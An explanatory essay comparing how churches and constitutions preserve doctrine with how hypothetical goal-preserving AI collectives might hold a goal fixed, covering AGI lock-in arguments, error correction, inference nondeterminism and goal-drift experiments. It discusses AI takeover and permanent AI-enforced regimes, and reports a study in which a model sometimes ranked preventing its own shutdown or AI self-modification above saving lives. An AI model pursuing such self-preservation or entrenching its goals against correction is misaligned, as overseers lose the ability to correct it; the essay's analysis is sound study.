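# Disanalogies between human doctrinal institutions and goal-preserving AI collectives

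## How human institutions guard a doctrine, and what an AI collective would be

A doctrinal institution is an organisation whose members treat certain founding beliefs, rules or aims as binding. Churches are old examples and states with written constitutions are more recent ones, so "doctrine" here includes a bill of rights as well as a creed. These institutions work hard to keep their doctrine as the founders left it, with very uneven results.

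Writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence have asked whether a group of AI systems could hold a goal fixed in a similar way, and for how long. Such groups have no track record, so writers tend to use the record of churches and states instead. How useful that record is depends on how alike the two cases are. A difference that weakens an inference from one case to another is called a disanalogy, and AI systems differ from priests and judges in some fairly basic ways.

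### Five ways of guarding a doctrine

The simplest way to guard a doctrine is to write it down, so that later members can check any claim about it against the text. New Hampshire's constitution, ratified in 1784, is still in force, and Friedman (2014), in *The Endurance of State Constitutions*, describes its structure and much of its detail as unchanged. This slightly overstates the continuity, since Friedman also reports that a convention in 1791 made significant revisions, including a clearer separation of powers.

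Texts leave gaps, and people who share a text still disagree about it. Institutions therefore appoint an interpreter, a person or body with the authority to say what the doctrine requires in a given case. In the United States, the Supreme Court interprets the Constitution. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton point out in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) that the Court's judges have filled in a vague eighteenth-century document to suit modern life, although it doesn't explicitly give them the power to review laws.

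Members also die or leave, so an institution has to train new ones. The French archbishop Marcel Lefebvre founded the Society of St. Pius X, a traditionalist Catholic group, in 1970. It opposes the reforms of the Second Vatican Council, the church meetings of the 1960s that, among other changes, allowed priests to say Mass in everyday languages instead of Latin. The society runs its own seminaries and schools, according to CBS News' *Catholic Church says 6 bishops from ultra-conservative SSPX society excommunicated* (2026), so it can train its own priests and pupils in what it regards as the Church's historic teaching.

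The same society's case shows how an institution disciplines dissenters. On July 1, 2026, the society consecrated four bishops without the pope's consent. The next day the Vatican's doctrine office excommunicated the four and the two bishops who had consecrated them, and declared the whole society in schism. It also declared invalid the confessions the society's priests hear and the marriages they perform. AP's *Vatican declares Society of St. Pius X in schism, excommunicates bishops* (2026) describes these penalties as well beyond the minimum in church law. But excommunication has a poor record of deterring the society. The Vatican imposed it on Lefebvre and four new bishops for the same offence in 1988, lifted it from the surviving bishops in 2009, and now faces a movement with an estimated 600,000 adherents.

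Many constitution writers also make their own text hard to change. Under Norway's constitution of 1814, one parliament proposes an amendment, and a later one must pass it by a two-thirds majority after a general election. The same clause forbids any amendment that would alter the constitution's "spirit". Ginsburg and Melton (2014), in *Norway's Enduring Constitution*, call this ban a forerunner of the unamendable provisions that Germany and other countries adopted much later.

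### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton traced the constitutional history of every independent state except the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006 and found 792 constitutional systems. Governments had replaced 518 of them and formally suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. The mean lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, about 7% lasted less than two years, and only 19% lasted fifty. The Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844. Governments also replaced long-established constitutions, as Sweden did in 1974 after 165 years.

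Other figures are in circulation, and they do not all measure the same thing. A mean adds up all the lifespans and divides by their number, so a few very old constitutions pull it upwards. A median is the age that half of them reach. The 17 years is a mean. The 18 years is a median, which the authors read off a survival curve, a statistical estimate that allows for constitutions whose final age nobody yet knows. (A mean below the median is odd when a fifth of constitutions pass fifty. Probably the mean counts those still in force at their age so far.)

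*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by the same three authors, changed the median to nineteen years. One Cambridge University Press page for the book has "nine", almost certainly a misprint, because the description is otherwise nearly word for word the same and the book's *Conclusion* gives nineteen, remarking that Thomas Jefferson had proposed exactly that term for a constitution. A low median would not be absurd in itself, since the early draft that Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton circulated in 2006 put the median at only eight years, far below the mean of 14.9.

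Jones (2025) points out in *Post-WWII Constitutional Downturn?* that the nineteen-year figure is a prediction from a model, although many people, including Ginsburg and Melton, repeat it as an "average". Jones's tally of observed lifespans gives a mean of 43 years in Western Europe and North America and about 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean. A worldwide figure is therefore a rather poor guide to any particular country.

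Elkins and colleagues treat a constitution as a bargain among the groups that live under it, which lasts as long as enough of them prefer it to starting again. Wars, coups and other crises strain the bargain. In their book, they identify three design features that drafters can use to help it last.

Flexibility means that people can adjust the constitution as circumstances change, by amending it or having courts reinterpret it. Flexibility had some of the largest effects in the 2007 study. A constitution whose procedures made amendment one standard deviation easier than average had a 70% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

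Inclusion is how much the public and its factions take part in writing, approving and upholding the text. People who took part are more likely to know what it contains and to join others in defending it. Public ratification lengthened the life of constitutions in democracies but not in autocracies, where a referendum involves little real consent.

The researchers had expected specificity, meaning the amount of detail and the range of topics, to make constitutions brittle, but they found long constitutions slightly more durable than short ones. According to Friedman's summary of their later explanation, bargaining over details reveals what each party is hiding, and parties that have put so much effort into a deal are slower to abandon it. A detailed text also gives them a reason to keep it up to date.

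These findings are correlations across countries. The analysis adjusts for war, coups, wealth and ethnic division, but a country at peace with itself may both write easy amendment rules and keep its constitution, even if the rules contribute little to its survival. The United States Constitution, the oldest still in force in the data, is a famous exception because it is low on all three features. The chapter *What Makes Constitutions Endure?* compares it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117.

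Still, if the finding on flexibility is even roughly right, making a doctrine hard to amend may not protect it, because people are more likely to discard the whole text when it no longer suits them. Easily amended texts last longer, but partly because people keep changing the contents.

### A text can outlast its meaning

Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as ended when a government formally suspends it or replaces it without following the constitution's own amendment procedure. A change in the constitution's meaning is a different event. Either can happen without the other, which matters a good deal for any comparison with AI.

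Some replacement constitutions change little. Afghanistan made minor changes to its constitution in 1990 and called the result a new one. Across 92 features that the researchers coded, replacement constitutions correlate with their predecessors at 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. Amended constitutions correlate at 0.98, so amendment usually changes much less, but South Korea has overhauled its whole system several times by amendment alone.

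Norway's constitution is the best example of a text that has lasted while slowly changing. Scholars there have counted 316 amendments since 1814. Voting rights have expanded from property holders and civil servants to every adult. In 1851 parliament lifted the constitution's ban on Jews in the kingdom, and in 1956 it lifted the ban on Jesuits. A monarchy with real powers became a parliamentary system. All of this happened under a clause that forbids changing the constitution's spirit, which suggests that such a clause protects whatever its current interpreters think the spirit is.

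A constitution can change even without formal amendment. *The Netherlands Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2015) describes how the Dutch monarch went from a real source of power to a figurehead, partly through changes that parliament, government and courts made in practice. The Dutch also rewrote 114 provisions in 1848, so thoroughly that some scholars regard the result as a separate constitution, though it is usually counted as a continuation of the 1815 document.

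Nineteen years is therefore a poor estimate of how long a human doctrine lasts. It is too short when a new document keeps the old commitments, and much too long when the old document has come to mean something else. Elkins and colleagues deliberately left interpretation out of their count because they saw no practical way to mark its boundaries across hundreds of cases. Comparing an AI goal that might last for centuries with a constitution that lasts nineteen years therefore means comparing how long a meaning survives with how long a document does.

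### What an AI collective would be

The AI systems discussed here are models like those that run chatbots and software agents. A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to an input. A training program sets the weights by giving the model an enormous number of examples and tasks, scoring its outputs, and repeatedly adjusting the weights slightly in whatever direction would have raised the score. After training, the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

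An operator runs a model by loading its weights onto computers and starting an instance, which is one running copy with its own inputs and memory. Thousands of instances can run from the same weights at once. Each has a context, meaning the instructions, history and notes available to it while it works. Two instances with identical weights can behave quite differently because their contexts differ. Loosely, the weights correspond to a person's education and temperament, and the context to the papers on their desk.

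A context has limited room and normally disappears when the instance stops. For longer jobs, developers add memory, usually files that one instance writes and that it or another instance can later read into its context. A snapshot is a stored copy of a model's weights from a given moment, plus any memory saved with them. An operator who keeps a snapshot can start an instance from it years later.

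An AI system's goal can be in the weights, as a tendency produced by training, or in the context, as a written instruction, and it is usually a mixture of the two. A written instruction resembles a constitution's text, while a trained tendency is closer to what a seminary tries to instil, so "the goal has not changed" can mean more than one thing for an AI system too.

A goal-preserving AI collective is a group of AI systems that share a goal and act together to stop it from changing. The goal might be one that most people would be glad to see last, or it might be a dictator's. Companies already run many AI instances on one task, but a group that guards its own goal over decades is hypothetical. The idea matters because papers such as *AGI and lock in* argue that advanced AI would make extremely stable institutions possible.

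Such a collective could use all the methods that human institutions use. Its members could place a written charter in every instance's context and appoint one instance to interpret it. They could train each successor (a newly trained or modified model that takes over from an earlier one) to follow the charter, shut down instances that depart from it, and require a large majority to change any of it.

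### Drift and application

Drift and application look alike from outside. Drift is a change in a doctrine or goal that its earlier holders would reject as a departure. Application is the use of an unchanged doctrine or goal to decide a case its founders did not foresee.

Suppose a collective has the goal of keeping a city's drinking water safe. Years later, a factory upstream begins to release a chemical that did not exist when the founders set the goal, and the instances start to filter it out. This is application, because the founders would recognise the new behaviour as pursuing their goal. Now suppose the instances gradually come to treat the water as safe whenever residents are not complaining. This is drift, because the founders would be appalled, even though the wording of the goal has not changed.

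Drift in this sense is a neutral term. The Norwegians who barred Jesuits from the kingdom in 1814 would presumably have objected to letting them in, but few people today would call the change a loss. It is also not always obvious which kind of change has taken place. At the consecrations of July 2026, the head of the Society of St. Pius X spoke of "a duty to keep the faith that the Church has always taught", Angelus News reports in *Vatican excommunicates SSPX bishops, declares group 'in schism'*. The society holds that Rome has departed from that faith, while Rome holds that the society has broken with the Church. Both appeal to the same founders, who cannot be consulted.

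### Five differences

AI systems differ from the human members of an institution in five respects that might bear on whether a goal stays the same.

- An operator can copy a model's weights exactly, whereas people pass a doctrine on through speech, writing and example, and alter it as they go.
- A collective could keep a snapshot of its founding model and question it later, a possibility that *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* likens to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the United States Constitution.
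- Human members age and die and new generations take their places, while a model's weights do not age and could stay in use indefinitely.
- Instances can exchange messages and settle on a joint course of action in seconds, where a church council or a constitutional convention may need months or years.
- Researchers can record everything that happens inside a model as it runs, and interpretability, the attempt to work out from that activity what a model represents or intends, has no equivalent for the mind of a bishop or a judge.

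## The argument that AI could preserve a goal far more easily

Each of the five differences seems to remove something that made human doctrines hard to keep. Together they suggest that an AI collective would have a much easier job than any church or state has had. Writers tend to make the points one at a time, but the whole argument runs roughly like this:

1. Human doctrines changed because copies lost detail, founders died, new members replaced old ones, distant members communicated slowly, and dissenters could hide what they thought.
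2. An AI collective would have none of these problems.
3. Nothing equally strong would take their place.
4. An AI collective could therefore preserve a goal far more easily than human institutions have preserved a doctrine.

Premise 1 is easy to accept too quickly because all five things have presumably changed some doctrines. But the conclusion follows only if they explain most of the change, since removing minor causes would leave the major ones in place. Premise 3 is the hardest to defend because it rules out causes that people may not have thought of yet, and there is no record of AI collectives to check it against.

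So it isn't enough to point out that AI systems differ from priests and judges. A difference supports the conclusion only if it passes a test with three parts:

- **The human feature was a real cause of doctrinal change.** Norway's parliament did not admit the Jesuits because a clerk had miscopied the ban.
- **AI systems really lack the feature.** A model's weights do not age, but its developer may still retire it and train another.
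- **No substitute cause appears.** A vote among a thousand instances gives little protection if they have all learned the same mistake.

### Feasible for millions of years

*AGI and lock in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that AI could easily preserve a goal. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in means that some feature of the world, such as the values of those in power, becomes very unlikely to change.

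"AGI and Lock-In" makes three claims about what would be possible with AGI. An institution could store a detailed specification of its values without losing any of it. With enough investment, it could staff itself with AI systems that pursue those values faithfully until an outside force stops them or the values themselves call for stopping. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

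Digital error correction can keep data intact almost indefinitely. The harder problem is that a system acting in the world has to keep learning, and learning might shift its values if they are mixed in with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be. Finnveden and colleagues propose an institution designed to stay stable even if its members' values shift. It would give the most power to systems that have learned little since their last test, have them supervise the more experienced ones, and restart an original version for important decisions. It could also keep its systems away from any argument or information that still unsettled them. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change.

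The paper expresses particular confidence that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because complete stagnation would be compatible with that stability. It expresses less confidence about longer periods, but still concludes that, leaving aside alien civilisations, a stable society lasting a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible. It presents its arguments about storage and defence as solid, and those about giving AI systems the right goal and keeping it there as somewhat less certain. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, but it cannot rule out every source of drift.

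This argument concerns what someone could build, and the paper explicitly does not estimate how likely anyone is to build it. The human record consists of what happened, mostly to people who had limited means and were not trying to prevent all change. That is another reason not to compare the nineteen-year figure for constitutions with a possible million years for an AI institution. A fairer comparison would be between the best that determined humans could have managed and the best that AI systems could manage, though the gap might still be enormous.

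### The alignment assumption

The argument also assumes that people can align AI systems with the institution's goal. An aligned system, as Finnveden and colleagues use the term, is good at achieving the goal and damages the institution only by accident. They acknowledge that alignment is an unsolved problem but argue that lock-in needs only a relatively simple version of it. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, so nobody would have to align anything much more capable. A dominant institution could ban rival AI systems, so it could use slow and wasteful methods. The alignment could also be approximate. For example, a system meant to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction could get some borderline cases wrong as long as it stopped the egregious ones.

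They explicitly do not address whether stable institutions would be possible after an AI takeover, a future where misaligned AI systems rule the world. This is a large gap, because one of the main worries about goal-preserving collectives is that one could have a goal nobody chose.

The argument applies only in part to a misaligned collective. Such a collective would have got its goal from a training process that failed to produce the intended one. To pass that goal on to a successor, it would have to solve its own alignment problem by making training produce a chosen goal, which its developers could not do.

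The collective could avoid the problem of aligning successors by building none and running more copies of itself instead. A reader's comment under Hanson's *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* makes the related point that if alignment is very hard, the first superhuman AI has a reason not to create improved versions of itself. But a collective that stops improving is safe only while no rival overtakes it. The conditions that make alignment "relatively simple" in *AGI and lock in*, such as plenty of time and no need to compete, mostly come from already being dominant. A misaligned collective that still shared the world with human developers wouldn't have them. It might be much better at alignment research than its developers were, but that is a further assumption, which an argument about well-aligned institutions does not establish.

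### Causes that are not on the list

Finnveden and colleagues also say that governments have been unstable in the past because of foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. This list fits premise 1 rather badly, although it concerns governments, and a doctrine can outlive the government that held it. Death is also among the five causes in premise 1, and rebellion is related to hidden dissent, but foreign intervention and new technology are not among them. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the risk that such regimes could become permanent, likewise attributes the fall of totalitarian states to war and resistance as well as failed succession.

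Japan shows how much outsiders can matter. While it was isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but the government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Exact copies of the old policy, or immortal officials to enforce it, would not obviously have prevented this.

The proposed remedy for foreign intervention is a world government or something similarly far-reaching. The proposed remedy for new technology is either a coalition so dominant that no invention could let a weaker faction overthrow it, or a world with nothing left to invent. These conditions would also help a human institution, so some of the predicted stability comes from having no rivals rather than from the nature of AI. But AI would make dominance easier to keep. Coups succeed when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, and an institution with aligned AI systems in those jobs would no longer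 depend on anyone's loyalty.

### From possible to likely

The philosopher William MacAskill adopts and extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a dominant power that wants to make a constitution permanent. The power trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution, gives it authority over the army and police, stores copies in several places, and reloads the original to check on later versions.

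MacAskill adds several ways values could last even without such an institution. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, and designers will choose those systems' goals. A dictatorship that designed its own population would not need to spy on it, because the citizens would sincerely support the regime. People might also learn to edit their own minds, and a zealot could choose a faith that no evidence would shake.

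He also argues that a government could achieve permanent control in stages. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then for forty. He calls the point at which this process sustains itself "lock-in escape velocity".

One obvious objection is that history has been in constant flux, so we should expect that to continue. MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins even though the ball always settles. The analogy shows that past change doesn't prove future change, but it doesn't show that history will settle like the ball rather than keep changing like the weather, which the sun keeps in motion by heating the air. For that he relies on the more specific claims that, until now, people have died and have been unable to determine the next generation's values or leave behind institutions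 that reliably represent them after death.

One of his illustrations is weaker than it looks. He supposes that Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained a close imitation of it, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. He writes that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. Finnveden and colleagues are more cautious about copying people, because human goals are partly selfish and copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. Copies of Stalin seem especially prone to this problem. AI systems built to serve a shared goal might avoid it, but that would be due to their alignment, which copying would only spread.

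MacAskill goes beyond feasibility and thinks it reasonably likely that events within our lifetimes will shape the future for an extremely long time. He expects about a third of the variance in the future's value to disappear this century. His conclusion is more modest in another way, because he cares about lasting influence of any kind, not only about goals that stay the same. He counts the liberal values of the American founders as having persisted for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form", though the founders would surely have rejected some of those modifications as departures. Early choices could therefore matter for millions of years, as he argues, even if no collective ever kept its goal free of drift.

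### Does immortality bring stable values?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts this argument. MacAskill made an earlier version of it in his book *What We Owe the Future*, and Hanson (2022) replied in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but people keep changing it, and it "rots". In a later post, *The End of Culture*, Hanson calls cultural decay the main way that firms now lose value.

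These examples are not equally good. A firm may last for centuries, but its staff do not, so turnover could explain why it changes after its founders retire. Software changes largely because programmers edit it, and a goal-preserving collective would try to control who could edit its members. The best example, which Hanson mentions only in passing, is that individual people change their values during their lifetimes, with no successor involved. *AGI and lock in* attributes such changes to physical conditions such as hunger, to ageing, to social pressure, and to new information and arguments. AI systems don't go hungry or grow old, but at least two of these four causes might still apply to them, since they take in new information and instances that work together could well put pressure on one another.

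Hanson also doubts "value modularity", the idea that an AI system would store its values separately, so that learning wouldn't change them. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument doesn't depend on it, since their supervisors and resets are meant for cases where learning does change the values. The remaining dispute is whether an institution could catch drift in its members before too many had drifted for it to notice.

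*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* presents the sharpest version of the worry. Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds to drift at very different rates from people if they inherit our mixture of reluctance to change things and admiration for activists who do. It is doubtful that a collective designed to prevent change would inherit that mixture. Hanson also uses "drift" to mean cultural change that makes a society worse at surviving, which is different from the drift that matters for goal preservation. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that competition among AI systems would cure the kind he describes. But a collective that let competition reshape its goal might survive very well while giving up everything its founders wanted.

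In *Can Systems Stop Culture Drift?* (2025), Hanson concedes that religions with sacred texts resisted change better than those without, especially when the texts were explicit. Similarly, English changed much more between *The Tempest* in 1611 and *Frankenstein* in 1818 than it has since, and he attributes the slowdown to dictionaries and formal grammars. He concludes that explicit systems of norms, with AI and surveillance to measure compliance, could hold values in place far more strongly than any ancient scripture did. Such systems might rot, as he thinks current legal systems are doing, but English and mathematics suggest that simple and robust ones need not.

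Hanson thinks the main obstacle is that modern societies do not want this kind of preservation. A goal-preserving collective wants it by definition, so his concession matters more for AI collectives than for the human cultures he was discussing. English may be too easy a comparison, though, because a dictionary that settles how to spell "justice" does not settle what justice requires.

### Competition as a substitute cause

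Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in human history, partly because advanced AI might lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky (2021) called this idea of lock-in one of the two weakest parts of the series and described his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

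He asks why past emperors and dictators could not preserve the status quo forever. Technology could remove most of the reasons he finds, including death, generational change, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to monitor what is going on. It seems less likely to remove competition between societies, because a government with complete control at home can still face an attack from abroad.

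Hanson's *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021) had made this point against Karnofsky, who had imagined virtual societies that reset to an earlier state whenever a forbidden change was about to happen. Hanson was writing about brain emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains, but much of the reasoning applies to AI models. He objected that these minds would be doing most of the world's work. Replacing them with copies from generations ago would be ruinously expensive, because the old copies would know how to work only in a world that no longer existed. Societies that did not pay for resets and spies would outcompete those that did. He allowed two exceptions, a world government and a situation in which defence is so much cheaper than attack that outsiders hardly matter. A reply beneath the post suggests a cheaper compromise, resetting the minds but keeping useful information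 such as research results.

Karnofsky accepts that competition might keep the world changing, but gives three reasons why it might not. A head start of a few months could give the first developer of advanced AI the equivalent of several centuries' lead. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to encroach on one another, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. He also notes that a society that rejects lock-in can change its mind in any later year, whereas a few years under a government that favours it could make the society's choice permanent. Even so, he says he is far from confident, and thinks most of his case for the century's importance would survive without lock-in.

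Competition can change a goal indirectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that aligned AI systems might be equally good at earning money or fighting wars whatever their ultimate goals, in which case no goal would have much of an advantage over another. Hanson's objection still applies, because it concerns the resources used to guard the goal. Every reset discards some experience, and every supervisor is a system that could have been doing something else. A dominant institution could sustain these losses indefinitely, but a collective with close rivals would be under constant pressure to guard its goal a little less.

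## Exact copying

Anyone who wants a doctrine to last has to copy something, and the choice of what to copy matters. An institution can copy a text, such as a creed or a constitution. It can try to copy an interpreter's dispositions, meaning how that interpreter would decide any possible case. Or it can try to reproduce conduct, meaning what an interpreter does in a particular situation.

A law student can download a perfect copy of a constitution in a second, but learning to read it the way an old judge does takes years and never fully succeeds. Even two judges who think exactly alike will rule differently if they hear different witnesses.

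Computers copy texts perfectly. They can also copy an AI interpreter's dispositions perfectly, because a model's weights are a file. But the copy will behave as the original did only if it is in the same situation.

### How error correction works

Stored data decays. Now and then a disk flips a bit (a single 0 or 1), and occasionally a fire destroys the whole disk. Error correction keeps such losses from accumulating. The simplest version works like this:

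1. Store several copies in different places.
2. At regular intervals, compare the copies bit by bit and treat the majority value as correct.
3. Overwrite or replace any copy that disagrees with the majority.
4. Repeat this often enough that a second copy rarely fails before the first has been repaired.

Suppose each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given month, so p = 10^-6. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same month. There are three possible pairs, and each pair fails together with probability p^2, so the risk is about 3p^2, or three in a trillion. With five copies, at least three would have to fail in the same month, and the risk falls to about 10p^3, or one in a hundred thousand trillion.

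The repairs matter as much as the vote. Without repairs, each copy would have a 63% chance of failing within a million months (about 83,000 years), and the majority would have a 69% chance of being wrong, so three unrepaired copies are worse than one. With monthly repairs, the risk of a wrong majority over the same period is roughly three in a million.

Engineers have more efficient codes than this. *AGI and lock in* cites a theorem from information theory showing that, for long enough messages, a fixed proportion of extra storage can make the chance of error arbitrarily small. Redundancy can also protect computation if several machines perform each step and pass the most common result to the next. The extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so even very large computations remain feasible.

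This arithmetic assumes that the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-hundred-million chance each month that a single event, such as a faulty software update, ruins all three copies. That is more than three thousand times the three-in-a-trillion risk from independent failures, so nearly all the danger comes from the shared event, and adding a fourth or fifth copy to the same system does not reduce that risk. Independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults but not for earthquakes, so the copies have to be far apart.

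A chain of teachers has no such vote or repair. If each teacher passes on 99% of what the previous one taught, about 61% is left after 50 steps, since 0.99^50 is roughly 0.61. To keep 99% over the whole chain, each teacher would have to pass on 99.98%. These percentages are illustrative and probably understate slightly how much human traditions preserve, because a pupil can learn from several teachers and go back to the text.

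### Scribes who lost almost nothing

When human doctrines are passed down as texts, copying errors sometimes account for almost none of the change. The core of the standard Hebrew Bible, the Masoretic Text, consists of consonants, because Hebrew writing originally left out most vowels. Before the first century CE, Jewish groups used several different versions. *The Bible and the Masoretic Text* (Tov 2017) reports that all streams of Judaism have accepted this one since then, and that quotations of it in rabbinic literature show only negligible deviations. Scribes copied it by hand for most of that time.

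In the second half of the first millennium, Jewish scribes called the Masoretes filled the margins of the Hebrew Bible with notes on spelling and on how often particular words occur, so that later scribes could check their work. New World Encyclopedia's *Masoretic Text* traces the habit of counting letters to ancient copyists, who were paid by the line and counted letters to estimate how much they had done. The same counts could reveal a missing or extra letter in a new copy, but not the substitution of one letter for another.

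Posen Library's *Establishing a Text of the Torah* recounts a rabbinic tradition that the Temple in Jerusalem had three Torah scrolls whose readings differed. One of them had "she" where it should have had "he". The rabbis' predecessors settled the differences by following the majority. Like any majority vote among copies, this method would have chosen the wrong reading if scribes had copied two of the scrolls from the same faulty original.

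Reciters of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, built redundancy into their recitation. In one pattern they recite the first word with the second, then the second with the third, and so on, so that nearly every word occurs twice, beside different neighbours. The reciters preserved the sounds of some words even after their meanings were lost. More than two thousand years ago, scholars were already compiling explanations of Vedic words that nobody understood.

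Interpretations of the Hebrew text also varied, even among readers who shared the same consonants. Tov notes that Karaite works use the same text as rabbinic ones. The Karaites are a Jewish movement that arose in the early Middle Ages and rejects the binding authority of the rabbis' oral tradition. Exodus forbids kindling a fire at home on the Sabbath. Rabbinic Jews light lamps beforehand and let them burn, whereas early Karaites sat in the dark, and many later Karaites came to allow the lamps.

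The Masoretes tried to preserve more than consonants. They added vowel signs based on oral tradition, and accents that showed how the words in a sentence belong together. These marks fixed much of how people should read the text aloud and parse it, but they could not fix what counts as kindling a fire on the Sabbath.

The claim that human doctrines changed because copies lost detail is much weaker for texts than for teaching. An AI collective that stored its charter without error would preserve it only slightly more accurately than diligent human scribes could.

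### Copying the interpreter

Institutions can already store their texts as files, and with AI they can store the interpreter too. *AGI and lock in* observes that writing such as the Bible records too little of its authors' views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about a new technology. An AI system could spend a long time discussing borderline cases and the purpose of each rule with an institution's founders, and an operator could then store the entire system.

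Every copy of those weights has the same dispositions as the original, so the 61% becomes 100%. No seminary or law school has come close to this. Losses in teaching must have caused some of the change in human doctrines, so exact copying removes one cause of drift.

People can easily overestimate what exact copying removes. Formation Research, an organisation that studies the risks of lock-in, contrasts digital entities with the leaders of North Korea, who have varied in personality, health and competence from one succession to the next. It holds that digital entities "don't fluctuate like that" and could keep control of a regime in exactly the same state forever. It compares them to an operating system, which behaves consistently even after someone replaces the hardware.

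The analogy to an operating system holds for the weights. But people mostly want an operating system to do the same thing every time, while an interpreter has to respond to whatever comes in. Weights are like a mathematical function that turns a context into an action. An exact copy is guaranteed to produce the same action only when given the same context, and two members of a working collective would rarely share one.

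Exact copying also affects how one might break up a bad lock-in. Formation Research suggests adding random noise to the weights of the system in charge. That would attack the part that error correction protects best, since the collective could compare the damaged weights with clean copies and restore them. The contexts would probably be an easier target.

### The same weights, different conduct

Identical weights can produce different outputs even from identical instructions. A model writes by repeatedly scoring every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Operators usually make this choice partly random, but they can set the randomness, called temperature, to zero so that the model always takes the highest-scoring token. In principle, it should then give the same answer every time.

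In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI lab Thinking Machines describes testing this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. Researchers sent it the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

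The cause is rounding. A computer that kept only three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would change nothing. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which they add numbers, so the scores depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this is enough to change which one the model picks. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect in current systems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that the number and type of chips also matter, and that in models that reason at length, an early rounding difference can grow into a different chain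 of thought.

Thinking Machines solved this problem by rewriting the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A collective could presumably accept this delay for its important decisions. It would have to be careful when changing hardware, because the fix does not guarantee the same results on a different chip. In any case, rounding affects the choice only when the options are nearly tied, and both statements about Feynman's birthplace are true.

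Different instructions have a much larger effect. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose the better outcome in each of a series of pairs. The 50 outcomes included saving a life in a particular region, receiving a sum of money and preventing the model's own shutdown. They asked the same questions in five contexts, with the model writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task.

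The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96, where 1 means the same order. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The trade-offs also changed a lot. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would exchange one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one context as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing the video script, and in none in the other three contexts.

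Not all of this should be called drift, because the study does not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the reader wants. A human ghostwriter would also pick different examples for Reddit and for a newspaper. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, found that scores changed substantially with the model's role in a decision, while the ranking of models stayed stable. Copies of one model therefore probably resemble each other more than they resemble other models. But the copies share only a broad order of priorities, and many of the hard cases for a doctrine are about the trade-offs within it.

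### Drift from a bad record

An agent's context also grows as it works, and most of what is added is a record of what the agent has already done. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how this affects the agent's goal. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The models then received news reports and emails that pushed against this goal, for example by complaining about poor returns, although none directly told them to change it.

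In a harder version, the model first had to pursue profit as a means to its real goal, then switch back to that goal. All four models drifted at least slightly at some point in the experiments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, staying almost perfectly on its goal for over 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit.

Arike and colleagues then tested whether the models drifted because the goal was too far back in the text. When they replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance was probably not the main cause. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with meaningless strings. The more of these exchanges the models saw, the more often they failed to return to their task. This suggests that the models were imitating their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations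 supporting that explanation were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. They scored drift at each step as the share of the portfolio in the wrong stocks, from 0 to 1. With profit as the goal and 30 steps of pressure towards lower emissions, every newer model stayed at or very close to 0. Only GPT-4o mini, which they included for comparison, drifted.

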